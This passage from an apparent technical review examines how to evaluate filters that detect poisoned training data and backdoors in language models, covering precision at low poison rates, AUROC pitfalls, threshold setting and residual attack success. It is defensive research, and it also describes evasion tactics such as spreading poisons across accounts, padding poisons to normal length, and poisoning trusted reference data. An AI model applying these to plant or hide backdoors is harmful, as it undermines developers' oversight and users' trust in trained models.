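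It makes more sense to compare each contributor's flags with the number expected by chance. If all 250 poisons in the running example came from one account, the filter would flag 240 of that account's examples, which would be hard to attribute to chance. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the poisons across many accounts. Honest contributors who write about unusual subjects might also get far more false alarms than expected, so a high count is a reason to read the contributor's examples before drawing any conclusion.

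The same problem arises in tracing a bad answer to the text that caused it. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) studies poisoned documents in retrieval systems, which look up text for a model to use in its answer. It points out that highlighting large passages may well include the poison, but leaves people with a result that is hard to trust and act on.

### Adding a second check

A slower check can be practical if it runs only on the examples the first check flagged. Li's method would take months on a million examples, but only about 41 hours on the 10,238 flagged in the running example.

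Suppose the second check catches 95% of poisons and has a false-positive rate of 2%, a ratio of 47.5 between the two rates. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, the odds that a flagged example is poisoned rise from 1 to 42 to slightly better than even. The final pile contains 228 poisons and 200 clean examples, a precision of 53%, and reading it at Erbacher's pace takes 36 hours instead of 853. However, the second check misses 12 of the poisons that the first filter caught.

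*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a program that uses two checks to trace malicious code to training files. After a user reports malicious output from a code-writing model, a language model summarises what is unsafe about the code and picks out the relevant snippet. A model that uses less compute then retrieves a fixed number of training files with similar snippets, and the language model compares each one with the summary. Only retrieved files can be flagged, so the number of false alarms can't exceed the number of files retrieved. CodeTracer has an advantage over an ordinary filter, though, because it starts with an example of the attack's effect.

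In most of their tests, Gao and colleagues added 20 poisoned files to 80,000 clean ones, the same 0.025% poison rate as in the running example. They measured accuracy and the false-positive and false-negative rates, but not precision. An accuracy of 99.9% would allow 80 errors. If all of those were false positives, precision would be only 20%, because the filter would flag 80 clean files along with the 20 poisoned ones.

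The figure of 53% for two checks depends heavily on their errors being independent. A strange but harmless example may look suspicious to both checks, and language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. By a standard formula, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

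Using a model from a different developer may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.24 across different models, and that neither model family, instruction style nor the random seed used in training fully explains the shared errors.

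The next table applies these correlations to false alarms in the running example, with the same two checks and the number of poisons caught held at 228. The table is only an illustration, because the studies measured all kinds of errors on other tasks, and their error rates were much higher than a 1% or 2% false-positive rate.

| Correlation between false alarms | Clean examples flagged by both | Precision | Reading time |
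|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 53% | 36 hours |
| 0.24 | about 3,540 | 6.0% | 314 hours |
| 0.34 | about 4,930 | 4.4% | 430 hours |
| 0.53 | about 7,580 | 2.9% | 651 hours |

At a correlation of 0.34, the second check would also flag almost half of the first filter's false alarms, even though it flags only 2% of clean examples overall. Checks that look at different things, such as a gradient score followed by a language-model judge, may have less correlated false alarms, but that needs testing.

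The evaluator can avoid guessing at the correlation between the two checks' errors by measuring the second check's false-positive rate on clean examples that the first filter flagged, and its recall on poisons that the first filter caught. The odds formula is then correct whether or not the errors are independent. A few hundred examples of each kind are enough to tell a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 50%.

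## Why AUROC does not settle whether a filter is usable

AUROC summarizes a filter's whole ranking, but a developer removes only the examples past one threshold, usually near the top of that ranking. Two filters with the same AUROC can therefore give very different results.

### What AUROC averages

AUROC is the filter's recall averaged equally over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, notes that critics consider this equal weighting wrong for most problems.

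Most of those rates are far too high for a usable filter. In the running example, a false-positive rate of 50% would delete about half a million clean examples. Yet rates above 50% always contribute at least half of the AUROC, because recall never falls as the filter flags more examples. A developer who can lose only 1% of the clean data can use only the part of the curve up to a 1% false-positive rate. A filter that catches no poisoned examples in that range and all of them beyond it has an AUROC of 0.99.

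AUROC doesn't change with the poison rate, because recall is calculated only from the poisoned examples and the false-positive rate only from the clean ones. This makes it convenient for comparing tests with different poison rates. But it also means a filter can have the same AUROC on two datasets even if its precision is 83% on one and 2.3% on the other.

Suppose Filter A ranks 90% of the poisons above every clean example and scatters the rest evenly among the clean scores. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Filter B scores every poison just above the 95th percentile of the clean scores, so 5% of the clean examples outrank each poison, and its AUROC is also 0.95.

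In the running example, Filter A catches 225 of the 250 poisons without removing any clean examples. Filter B catches none until it has removed about 50,000 clean examples, and then it catches all 250.

Most developers would choose Filter A, although it leaves 25 poisons in the data. Removing each of those would mean discarding roughly 40,000 clean examples. But when Souly and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5-turbo, 20 poisons were enough for 80% attack success at one of their learning rates, so a developer with data to spare might prefer Filter B.

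### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a similar gap in real detectors. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads. The detectors score records of what agents did rather than training data, but they also have to find a few bad cases among many harmless ones.

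One detector, a simple statistical model, had an AUROC of 0.879. The researchers set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in its training data. On the test data, it caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. At the running example's rate of 0.025%, its precision would be about 0.1%.

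The detector's false positive rate also depended on the kind of harmless session. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of those labeled as hard cases in the benchmark. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. AUROC also changes with this mix, so a figure from one clean dataset may not hold on another.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. It flags a session if the model objects to any step. They ran it with two models on the same benchmark:

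| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Recall | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| False-positive rate | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks | 9.6% | 32.0% |

The AUROCs are almost identical, but at the published decision rule Llama raised more than four times as many false alarms.

### A lost ranking or a misplaced threshold

A filter can fail because its scores no longer separate poisons from clean data, or because its threshold is too high or too low. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, produced both failures in filters for retrieval systems. These filters check documents when a user asks a question, not when a developer trains a model.

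The researchers trained a scorer to estimate the probability that a document is poisoned, and flagged any document that scored at least 0.5. On a set of medical documents, it caught every poison and flagged no clean documents. But the poisons were much shorter than the clean documents, so the researchers padded them to normal length with three kinds of filler and tested the same scorer again.

| Padding added to the poisons | AUROC | Missed at 5% FPR | Missed at the 0.5 threshold |
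|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Made-up words | 0.999 | 0% | 97.4% |
| Real sentences with the words shuffled | 0.953 | 32.1% | 98.6% |
| Real sentences | 0.880 | 57.0% | 98.5% |

With made-up words, the ranking was still almost perfect, and a looser threshold would have caught every poison, so the threshold was the only problem. With shuffled sentences, the AUROC was still high at 0.953, but the scorer missed almost every poison at its own threshold. It also missed about a third when the researchers chose a threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate, so the ranking was worse too.

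The scorer had learned to treat short documents as suspicious. When the researchers retrained it without document length as an input, its miss rate on the shuffled-sentence version was 2.6%, compared with 98.8% for the full scorer in the same experiment. A different type of model, trained on the same inputs, including length, caught every padded poison. The failure is therefore specific to this scorer, though the test used only 40 questions.

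Resetting a filter's threshold helps only if its scores still separate poisoned documents from clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym reset the threshold using the scores of clean documents. For poisons padded with real sentences, this cut the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false-positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points. When they also removed the copy of the user's question that the attack had put in each poisoned document, AUROC fell to 0.503, about the same as guessing, and resetting the threshold changed the miss rate by less than three percentage points.

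A training-data filter with a fixed threshold could fail in the same way. Suppose GradSentry uses its default threshold of 0.7. If the poisons in a new dataset all score around 0.6 and the clean examples around 0.3, AUROC would be close to 1, but the filter would remove almost nothing.

### When poisons get the lower scores

Some filters separate poisoned samples from clean ones well but rank the clean ones as more suspicious. The high-perplexity filter in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which measured perplexity with the small language model GPT-2, did this on two of its three tasks. The triggers were answer labels in a different format, tweets about AI, and harmless requests about self-harm prevention or drug safety.

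| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Recall at up to 5% FPR | AUROC if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% | 0.586 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% | 0.902 |
| Sensitive but harmless requests | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.916 |

The last column is one minus the AUROC, which is the AUROC a filter would have if it removed low-perplexity text instead. Two of those figures look good, but reporting them as the reversed filter's results would be unfair, because the evaluator would have chosen the direction after seeing which examples were poisons.

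Whether high or low scores indicate poison also varies between attacks. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, high perplexity identified the original medical poisons with an AUROC of 0.993, so a filter that flagged low perplexity would have failed badly. A score that treats short documents as suspicious had an AUROC of 1.000 on the medical poisons but 0.098 on financial ones, which were longer than the clean documents.

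Choosing the better direction afterwards also inflates the reported AUROC of useless filters, because it can never fall below 0.5. In a test with 33 poisons and many clean examples, a filter that scores at random would average about 0.54.

Even a genuine AUROC of 0.916 in the reversed direction would not show that the filter is usable. A filter can have an AUROC as high as 0.95 and still catch no poisoned samples at a 5% false-positive rate, as Filter B does. To find out whether the reversed filter is usable, the evaluator would have to measure recall again with the scores reversed.

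A fair test fixes beforehand whether high or low scores are flagged, perhaps using other attacks, and then tries the filter on a new attack. The filter could also flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. RAGuard, one of the filters in Kumar and Sahaym's study, does this in one of its three checks. The two ends then have to share the false alarms that the developer can accept, so with a 5% limit, each end might get 2.5%.

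### The argument over precision-recall area

Many researchers recommend replacing AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve when one class is rare. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall. The next table compares this area with several other measures for the two example filters.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
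|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision-recall area at a 5% poison rate | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Precision-recall area at a 0.025% poison rate | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 90.1% | 0% |
| Recall at 10% FPR | 91% | 100% |
| Average recall from 0% to 1% FPR | 90% | 0% |
| Average recall from 0% to 10% FPR | 90.5% | 50% |

*VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and gives the usual argument for using the area under the precision-recall curve. Common cases can dominate AUROC, so a large improvement in finding rare ones may barely change it. Suppose a filter in the running example ranks 5,000 clean examples above all 250 poisons, and a better version ranks only 50 above them. AUROC rises only from 0.995 to 0.99995, but precision at the threshold that catches every poison rises from 4.8% to 83%.

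McDermott and colleagues dispute the general claim that precision-recall area is better when one class is rare. They show that this area can be written in almost the same form as AUROC, which is 1 − average FPR. With *p* as the poison rate:

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of (FPR / share of all examples flagged)

AUROC and average precision can both be calculated from the false-positive rates found by using each poisoned sample's score as the threshold in turn. Average precision divides each rate by the share of all samples flagged at that threshold, which gives much more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

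In the running example, swapping a poison with the clean example ranked just above it adds four billionths to AUROC, wherever the pair is in the ranking. The gain in precision-recall area depends on the pair's position. It is 0.002 if they are the two most suspicious examples in the dataset, but less than a billionth if the poison is the 100th and is at rank 50,000.

McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between AUROC and precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positive class is. They recommend AUROC when it is unknown how harmful each kind of mistake is or when missing a positive case is especially harmful, and precision-recall area when false positives are much more harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly argues that a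 lower precision-recall area for rare events doesn't show that AUROC overestimates performance, because the two areas measure different things.

Many papers claim that precision-recall area is always better than AUROC for rare cases, often with little support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

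They also found that tuning a model to increase the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and this tuning made the ranking within the second group worse. The effect was mild on real datasets. For a poisoned-sample filter, the groups might be data sources, and tuning could improve detection in a heavily poisoned source but not in one with only a few poisons.

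Some evidence favours precision-recall area for comparing filters. Beam simulated how well each measure distinguishes between classifiers of similar quality, given random variation in the test set. AUROC usually did better, but precision-recall area did better among high-quality classifiers for rare outcomes, and good poison filters fit that description. Beam also warns that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the test set has few positive cases.

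A poison filter doesn't fit neatly into either of McDermott and colleagues' categories, because missed poisons may leave a working backdoor and the developer can lose only a limited amount of clean data. In the table, Filter A has a much higher precision-recall area, but it would be the wrong choice for a developer who can discard a little over 5% of the data and whose model would learn the backdoor from 25 poisons.

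The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the poison rate, and a random filter's area is roughly equal to that rate. To account for this, Abbasi and colleagues measure recall and the false-positive rate at each threshold, calculate the precision for a chosen attack rate, and average the results. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, the average is 0.523 when 10% of sessions are attacks, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%.

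### Recall at a low false-positive rate

A more direct approach is to decide how much clean data the developer can lose and report the filter's recall at that limit. This became a standard measure in research on membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular example was in a model's training data.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed why averages had been misleading in research on membership inference. They tested a simple attack that guesses an example was in the training data if the model has a low loss on it. On an image classifier, with equal numbers of training and non-training examples, the attack was right 60% of the time. But it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. Among the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only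 48% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with a ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low rates visible. In the running example, a filter at those rates wrongly flags about 1,000 and 10 clean examples, respectively.

Membership inference and poison filtering have different aims, though. An attacker who identifies 0.1% of the people in a medical dataset with certainty has done serious harm. A filter that finds 0.1% of the poisons with certainty might reveal the attack but would not stop it. A filter test should therefore report recall at several false-positive rates, up to the highest the developer could accept, because catching more poisons may justify losing more clean data.

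Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) object in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* that recall at a low false-positive rate does not account for how rare positive cases are. They therefore also calculate precision at a realistic base rate, as in the previous section.

If people will read the flagged examples, limiting the share that are clean makes more sense. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) uses a measure based on the highest recall possible under such a limit. With a 5% limit, Filter A still catches 90% of the poisons and Filter B catches none.

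In its simplest form, partial AUROC is the average recall over a range of low false-positive rates, as in the last two rows of the table above. It depends less on an arbitrary choice of point than recall at a single false-positive rate does, but the range still has to be realistic. For example, Filter B scores 50% over the range from 0% to 10% but zero from 0% to 1%. *LeakBoost* (2026), a study of membership inference, uses partial AUROC alongside recall at a low false-positive rate and reports full AUROC only for reference.

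The scale can also cause confusion. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) uses partial AUROC up to a 10% false-positive rate in a contest to detect faulty machines by sound. By its formula, random scores would give about 5%. The baseline systems all score between 50% and 61%, even where AUROC is below 50%, so the organisers probably rescaled the results to make chance equal 50%. On that scale, Filter B would score 74% instead of 50%.

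All of these measures depend on finding the threshold that gives the intended false-positive rate. Evaluators normally find it using the test labels, which a developer doesn't have. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) retested Carlini and colleagues' stronger attack with a threshold set on separate models. The actual false-positive rates differed from the intended ones, and precision often fell substantially when members made up 10% or less of the examples. At very low false-positive rates, which examples were flagged also varied greatly between training runs, while the rankings were more stable.

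## Setting the threshold and checking the false-positive rate

A developer filtering a real dataset has no poison labels and usually doesn't know the poison rate, so they have to set the threshold using the filter's scores or other data.

Counting the flagged examples doesn't help much in telling whether a dataset is poisoned. In the running example, the filter flags 10,238 of a million examples, including 240 poisons. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1.024% would flag about as many in a clean dataset of the same size. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would need to know the false-positive rate to within about two hundredths of a percentage point.

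### The main rules

| Rule | Main assumption | Effect on data with no poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of the scores on trusted clean data | The trusted data resemble the clean training data | Removes roughly the chosen percentage |
| Fixed share of the dataset | All the poisons fit within that share | Always removes that share |
| Multiple of an assumed number of poisons | The assumed number is high enough | Always removes that many examples |
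| Gap or cluster in the scores | Poisons form a separate group and clean data do not | May remove nothing, unless a default applies |
| A judge's yes or no | The judge can recognise a poison | May remove nothing |

**Trusted clean data.** A developer who can lose 1% of the clean data can score a trusted clean set and put the threshold at its 99th percentile. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe an exact version of this rule, which gives each new example a p-value:

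p-value = (1 + number of trusted examples that score at least as high) / (1 + number of trusted examples)

Flagging every example with a p-value of 1% or less keeps the average false-positive rate at or below 1%, whatever the score measures. The guarantee holds only if the trusted examples and the clean training examples are independent draws from the same distribution. With *n* trusted examples, the p-value can't fall below 1/(*n* + 1), so at a target of 0.024% the rule flags nothing unless there are at least 4,166 trusted examples.

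The actual false-positive rate can miss the target. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which describes a detector for triggers in users' prompts, set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on about 100 harmless prompts. The target rate was therefore 5%, and the actual rates in four tests were 5% to 8%. Chance alone could explain the difference, since a threshold set on 100 examples can easily give a true rate anywhere from 2% to 11%.

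A false-positive rate far from its target suggests that the trusted data differ from the data being filtered. Kumar and Sahaym tested a retrieval filter called DRS with a target of 1%, and it flagged 10.3% of the clean documents on average. They set its threshold on the 50 documents closest to each question but tested it on the ten closest, which may score differently.

The trusted data may also contain poisons. Bashari and colleagues show that this usually makes the rule too cautious, because the poisons' high scores raise the threshold and the filter catches less. With a strict target, a few poisons in the trusted data can make the filter miss most of the poisons in the training data. Suppose a developer has 12,500 trusted examples and a target of 0.024%, which puts the threshold at the third-highest score. If 30 of the trusted examples are poisons of the same kind as those in the training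 data, and poisons outrank all clean examples, the filter will catch only about 10% of the poisons. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five defences that rely on trusted data, all of which failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned.

Deleting the highest-scoring trusted examples removes unusual clean examples along with the real outliers, which lowers the threshold and raises the false-positive rate above the target. Bashari and colleagues instead have people check perhaps the 50 highest-scoring examples and remove only the real outliers.

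The variance version of Li's influence-function detector, described earlier, removes a fixed share of the dataset. In the running example, almost everything it removed would be clean. A fixed share can also be too small. If 20% of a dataset were poisons, removing the top 5% could catch at most a quarter of them.

One rule is to remove a fixed multiple of the assumed maximum number of poisons. It dates from an early backdoor defence for image classifiers, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) presented in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Their algorithm scores each class of image separately and removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. In their experiments on a dataset with ten classes of 5,000 images each, as few as 250 poisons in one class created a backdoor. With 250 as the assumed maximum, the algorithm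 as written would remove 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total, at least 3,500 of them clean.

Knowing the exact poison rate doesn't make up for a poor ranking. When half of a dataset was poisoned, Li and colleagues used one of TraceGuard's rankings to remove exactly half of it. This caught 50.8% of the poisoned samples, about as many as random removal would have.

**A gap or cluster.** A rule that looks for two groups can in principle find only one and remove nothing. Zhao and colleagues ran three filters of this type on datasets with no poisons:

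| Clean dataset | GradSentry removed | GraCeFul removed | CUBE removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.64% | 47.54% | 20.55% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.06% | 4.30% | 33.84% |
| CoQA | 0.06% | 22.36% | 43.24% |
| NQ | 0.58% | 8.34% | 8.84% |

They suggest that clustering may force some clean examples into an "abnormal" group when the data are varied. GradSentry did much better, but its default threshold of 0.7 may be too low for WebQA, where the best thresholds in tests with poisoned samples were between 0.81 and 0.82.

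TraceGuard also looks for a gap, but it always removes some examples. If no cut-off separates the examples well enough, it removes the smallest fraction on its list.

A language-model judge that answers yes or no has no numerical threshold, but its instructions determine how readily it flags an example. Draganov and colleagues tested a judge that read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and then removed every example that matched one. It removed 7.8% of a clean dataset, perhaps because asking a model for suspicious themes encourages it to find some.

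### Why the test labels can't set the threshold

A threshold chosen with the test labels shows how well the filter could perform if the developer already knew which samples were poisoned. GradSentry, for example, normally uses gradients from the model's output layer, but Zhao and colleagues also tried other layers. For one middle layer, the best threshold chosen with the labels gave an F1 of 95.4%, while GradSentry's automatic threshold gave 18.2%. With a 10% poison rate and 100% recall, an F1 of 18.2% means that the filter flagged the entire dataset. For the output layer, the two thresholds gave 99.9% and 99.8%, so the automatic rule worked well there.

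The best threshold also varied between language models, from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B to about 0.80 for Vicuna-7B. A value tuned on one model's labelled poisons could therefore fail on another model.

Arp and colleagues include this mistake in their list and recommend setting thresholds on a separate validation set. For a poison filter, that means using one set of clean examples to choose the threshold and another to check it. If the evaluator uses known poisons to tune the filter, the final test should use different attacks.

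A threshold set on data kept separate from the test data may still not suit new data. Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold of one hijacking detector to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, and its false-positive rate on the standard test was 0.1%. They then trained it on four of five kinds of work, such as email and coding, and tested it on the fifth, holding out each kind in turn. Its AUROC never fell below 0.90, but the threshold failed in all five cases. In three, the false-positive rate rose to between 4.6% and 10.6%, and in the other two, recall fell to 34.5% and 62.0%.

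They also tried resetting thresholds without labels, using 200 sessions from the new kind of work and aiming to flag the same share of sessions as before. For one detector, this lowered the false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. For another, recall fell to 12–27% when they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, so flagging the same share doesn't ensure that the filter still catches the attacks.

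### How much clean data the check needs

Suppose the evaluator has fixed the threshold and the filter flags none of *n* independent clean examples. If the true false-positive rate were *f*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

In the running example, the filter needs a false-positive rate of 0.024% for half of the examples it flags to be poisons. Supporting that rate takes about 12,500 clean examples with no false positives, and supporting a rate of 0.001% takes about 300,000.

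Many tests are far smaller. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, and they correctly reported an upper bound of 0.4% on the false-positive rate rather than a rate of zero. At the running example's poison rate, a detector with a 0.4% false-positive rate and the same 76.3% recall would have a precision of only about 5%.

The evaluator needs more clean examples if the filter raises any false alarms:

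| False alarms seen | Clean examples needed to support 0.024% | Clean examples needed to support 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,500 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 19,800 | 474,000 |
| 3 | 32,300 | 775,000 |
| 10 | 70,700 | 1,700,000 |

Three false alarms among 12,500 examples is a rate of 0.024%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005% to 0.07%. In the running example, that interval corresponds to between 50 and 700 false alarms, so precision could be from about 83% down to about 25%.

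A good filter can also fail the check by chance. If its true false-positive rate were 0.0048%, a fifth of the target, it would have a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm among 12,500 examples. An evaluator who expects a rate close to the target needs a much larger sample.

The guarantee for trusted data holds only on average. With 4,166 trusted examples and the threshold at their highest score, the false-positive rate averages 0.024% over all the trusted sets the developer might have drawn, but any one set has a 37% chance of a higher rate. With 12,500 trusted examples and the threshold still at the highest score, the chance of exceeding 0.024% falls to 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) found a similar limit in simulations of the share of flagged examples that are false alarms. Ordinary p-values kept this share under control for a particular trusted set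 only when that set was very large, whereas a corrected version did so for at least 90% of sets.

### Near-duplicates and filters that compare examples

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the clean examples are independent. If 12,500 examples consist of 1,250 groups of ten near-copies, and the filter always treats near-copies alike, the evaluator has only 1,250 independent results. The upper bound is then 0.24% instead of 0.024%.

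If near-copies get similar but not identical treatment, a standard approximation is:

effective number of examples = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of examples in each group and *r* is the correlation between false alarms within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 12,500 examples are equivalent to about 2,270 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of 0.13% on the false-positive rate.

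Conversations from one user, pages from one website and answers generated from one prompt can be related in this way. To account for related sessions, Abbasi and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole groups that shared a task. This doesn't work when there are no false alarms, because every resample also has none. The cautious choice is then to use the number of groups as *n*.

Deleting the near-copies first would simplify the calculation, but it could change the false-positive rate. If the training data contain many copies of a licence notice and the filter flags that notice, the developer will lose every copy.

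The calculation also assumes that the threshold is fixed and that each example's score doesn't depend on the other examples. Filters such as TraceGuard and GraCeFul compare examples with one another, so one change in the grouping can flag thousands at once. For these filters, the evaluator should run the whole filter on several clean datasets of realistic size and make-up, and report the share removed in each run. The evaluator could instead mix known clean examples into the real dataset and count how many the filter removes, which also shows how it behaves when poisons may be present.

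### False-positive rates by source

Li and colleagues' tests on unpoisoned image-text data show how much the source matters. They ran TraceGuard separately on CC3M (captioned web images), COCO (captioned everyday photographs) and CIRR (examples for an image-search task), then on a mixture with equal numbers of examples from four sources.

| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed from the mixture |
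|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| COCO training set | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO validation set | 5.01% | 5.73% |
| CIRR | not tested | 25.77% |
| All four together | – | 20.00% |

TraceGuard removed eight times as large a share of CC3M when it was part of the mixture as when it was filtered alone. TraceGuard ranks each example against the rest of the dataset, so ordinary web captions may look unusual next to captions written in another style. A developer who tested each source separately would have expected to lose 5% to 10% of the data, not 20%. Losing so much from one source can also change what the model learns, which a later section covers.

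TraceGuard made these errors even when several of its measures agreed. In CC3M, it removed 43.5% of the clean examples that ranked in the top 10% on at least three of its six measures.

A filter's false-positive rate can vary as much even when its threshold is fixed. Kumar and Sahaym tested the first stage of TrustRAG, a retrieval filter that uses the same similarity thresholds in every domain. That stage removed 1.4% of the clean medical documents and 66.5% of the clean financial ones.

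The false-positive rate also varies with the judge model. On the benchmark discussed in the previous section, AlignmentCheck raised far fewer false alarms with Claude Sonnet 5.5 than with Llama 3.3 70B. On a second benchmark, Abbasi and colleagues found the opposite, with Claude flagging 31.3% of the harmless sessions and Llama 22.1%.

An overall false-positive rate is therefore an average that depends on the mix of sources. Suppose 2% of the million examples in the running example are code, and a filter flags 10% of the code and 0.1% of everything else. It will raise about 2,980 false alarms, 2,000 of them on code. An estimate based on ordinary prose would be about 1,000.

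Each source also needs enough clean examples. If a clean test set of 12,500 contains only 250 pieces of code and the filter flags none of them, the upper bound on the false-positive rate for code is still 1.2%.

### Hard clean examples

A random clean sample may contain very few of the examples that a filter is most likely to mistake for poisons. The evaluator should collect some deliberately:

- Refusals of harmful requests. Some attacks teach a model to refuse, as in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, so ordinary refusals can look like poisons. A judge may also react to the harmful request and overlook the safe answer.
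- Code. The word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues tested picked out the formatting of code blocks, which had nothing to do with the attack.
- Rare languages. A small model used to compute perplexity or representations has probably seen little text in them, so its scores may be extreme.
- Templated text, such as product listings and legal notices. Filters that look for repeated wording or tight clusters will find both here.
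- Unusual phrases used innocently. The triggers in Zhao and colleagues' tests included "cf", "mn", a sentence about watching a 3D film, and text in the style of the Bible. The matching clean examples would be a footnote with "cf." in it, an address in Minnesota, a film review and a real Bible passage.

If the evaluator trains a model on clean examples that contain the test's actual trigger, their normal answers could teach the model to ignore the trigger and make the attack look weaker than it is. It is safer to score these examples with the filter but leave them out of the training run.

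Three hundred clean examples of each kind are enough to reveal a false-positive rate of 10%, but even finding no false positives among them would only show that the rate is probably below 1%. The evaluator should report the rate for each kind separately, and estimate the overall rate by weighting each kind by its share of the real training data. Without this weighting, a test set made up mostly of hard cases would exaggerate the overall rate.

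## Measuring what the missed poisons still do

The earlier results for GraCeFul showed that the number of poisons a filter misses poorly predicts whether the attack still works. To find out, the evaluator has to retrain the model on the filtered data and compare it with several other models.

### Why recall is a poor guide

In practice, attack success rises with the number of poisons along something closer to an S-shaped curve than a straight line, so a filter with 90% recall may not cut attack success by 90%. The next table applies the formula given earlier, which Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning experiments, to a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 poisons.

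| Recall | Poisons left | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 86% |
| 50% | 50 | 86% |
| 75% | 25 | 70% |
| 80% | 20 | 55% |
| 90% | 10 | 11% |
| 95% | 5 | 1% |

Catching the first 50 poisons achieves almost nothing. Once the filter has caught 75, catching another 15 cuts attack success from 70% to 11%.

The formula treats all poisons as equally potent, which they may not be. Draganov and colleagues studied Phantom Transfer, an attack that gives a model a favourable view of a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They compared sets of 5,000 poisons that all promoted Catholicism but answered different kinds of question. The model named Catholicism as its favourite religion more than half the time after training on one kind, but less than 20% of the time after training on the other.

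If a filter tends to miss the more potent poisons, the attack will remain more effective than the filter's recall suggests. A filter could instead tend to miss the weaker ones. Li and colleagues made weaker versions of five attacks on image-text models, keeping the number of poisons the same, and found that TraceGuard's measures separated the stronger versions from clean data more clearly. This compares whole attacks, not poisons within one attack, but it suggests that a filter like TraceGuard might miss weak poisons first.

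Tests of ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons image-text data through the text alone, show that recall can reveal little about what the missed poisons still do. The tests covered four filters, one of which removed nothing. The others were TraceGuard; CLIPScore, which removes pairs whose image and text match poorly; and VDC, which uses vision-language models to look for inconsistencies between image and text.

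| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 91.3% | 4.1% | up 0.9 points |
| CLIPScore | 93.7% | 4.1% | down 46.1 points |
| VDC | 93.8% | 31.1% | up 0.1 points |

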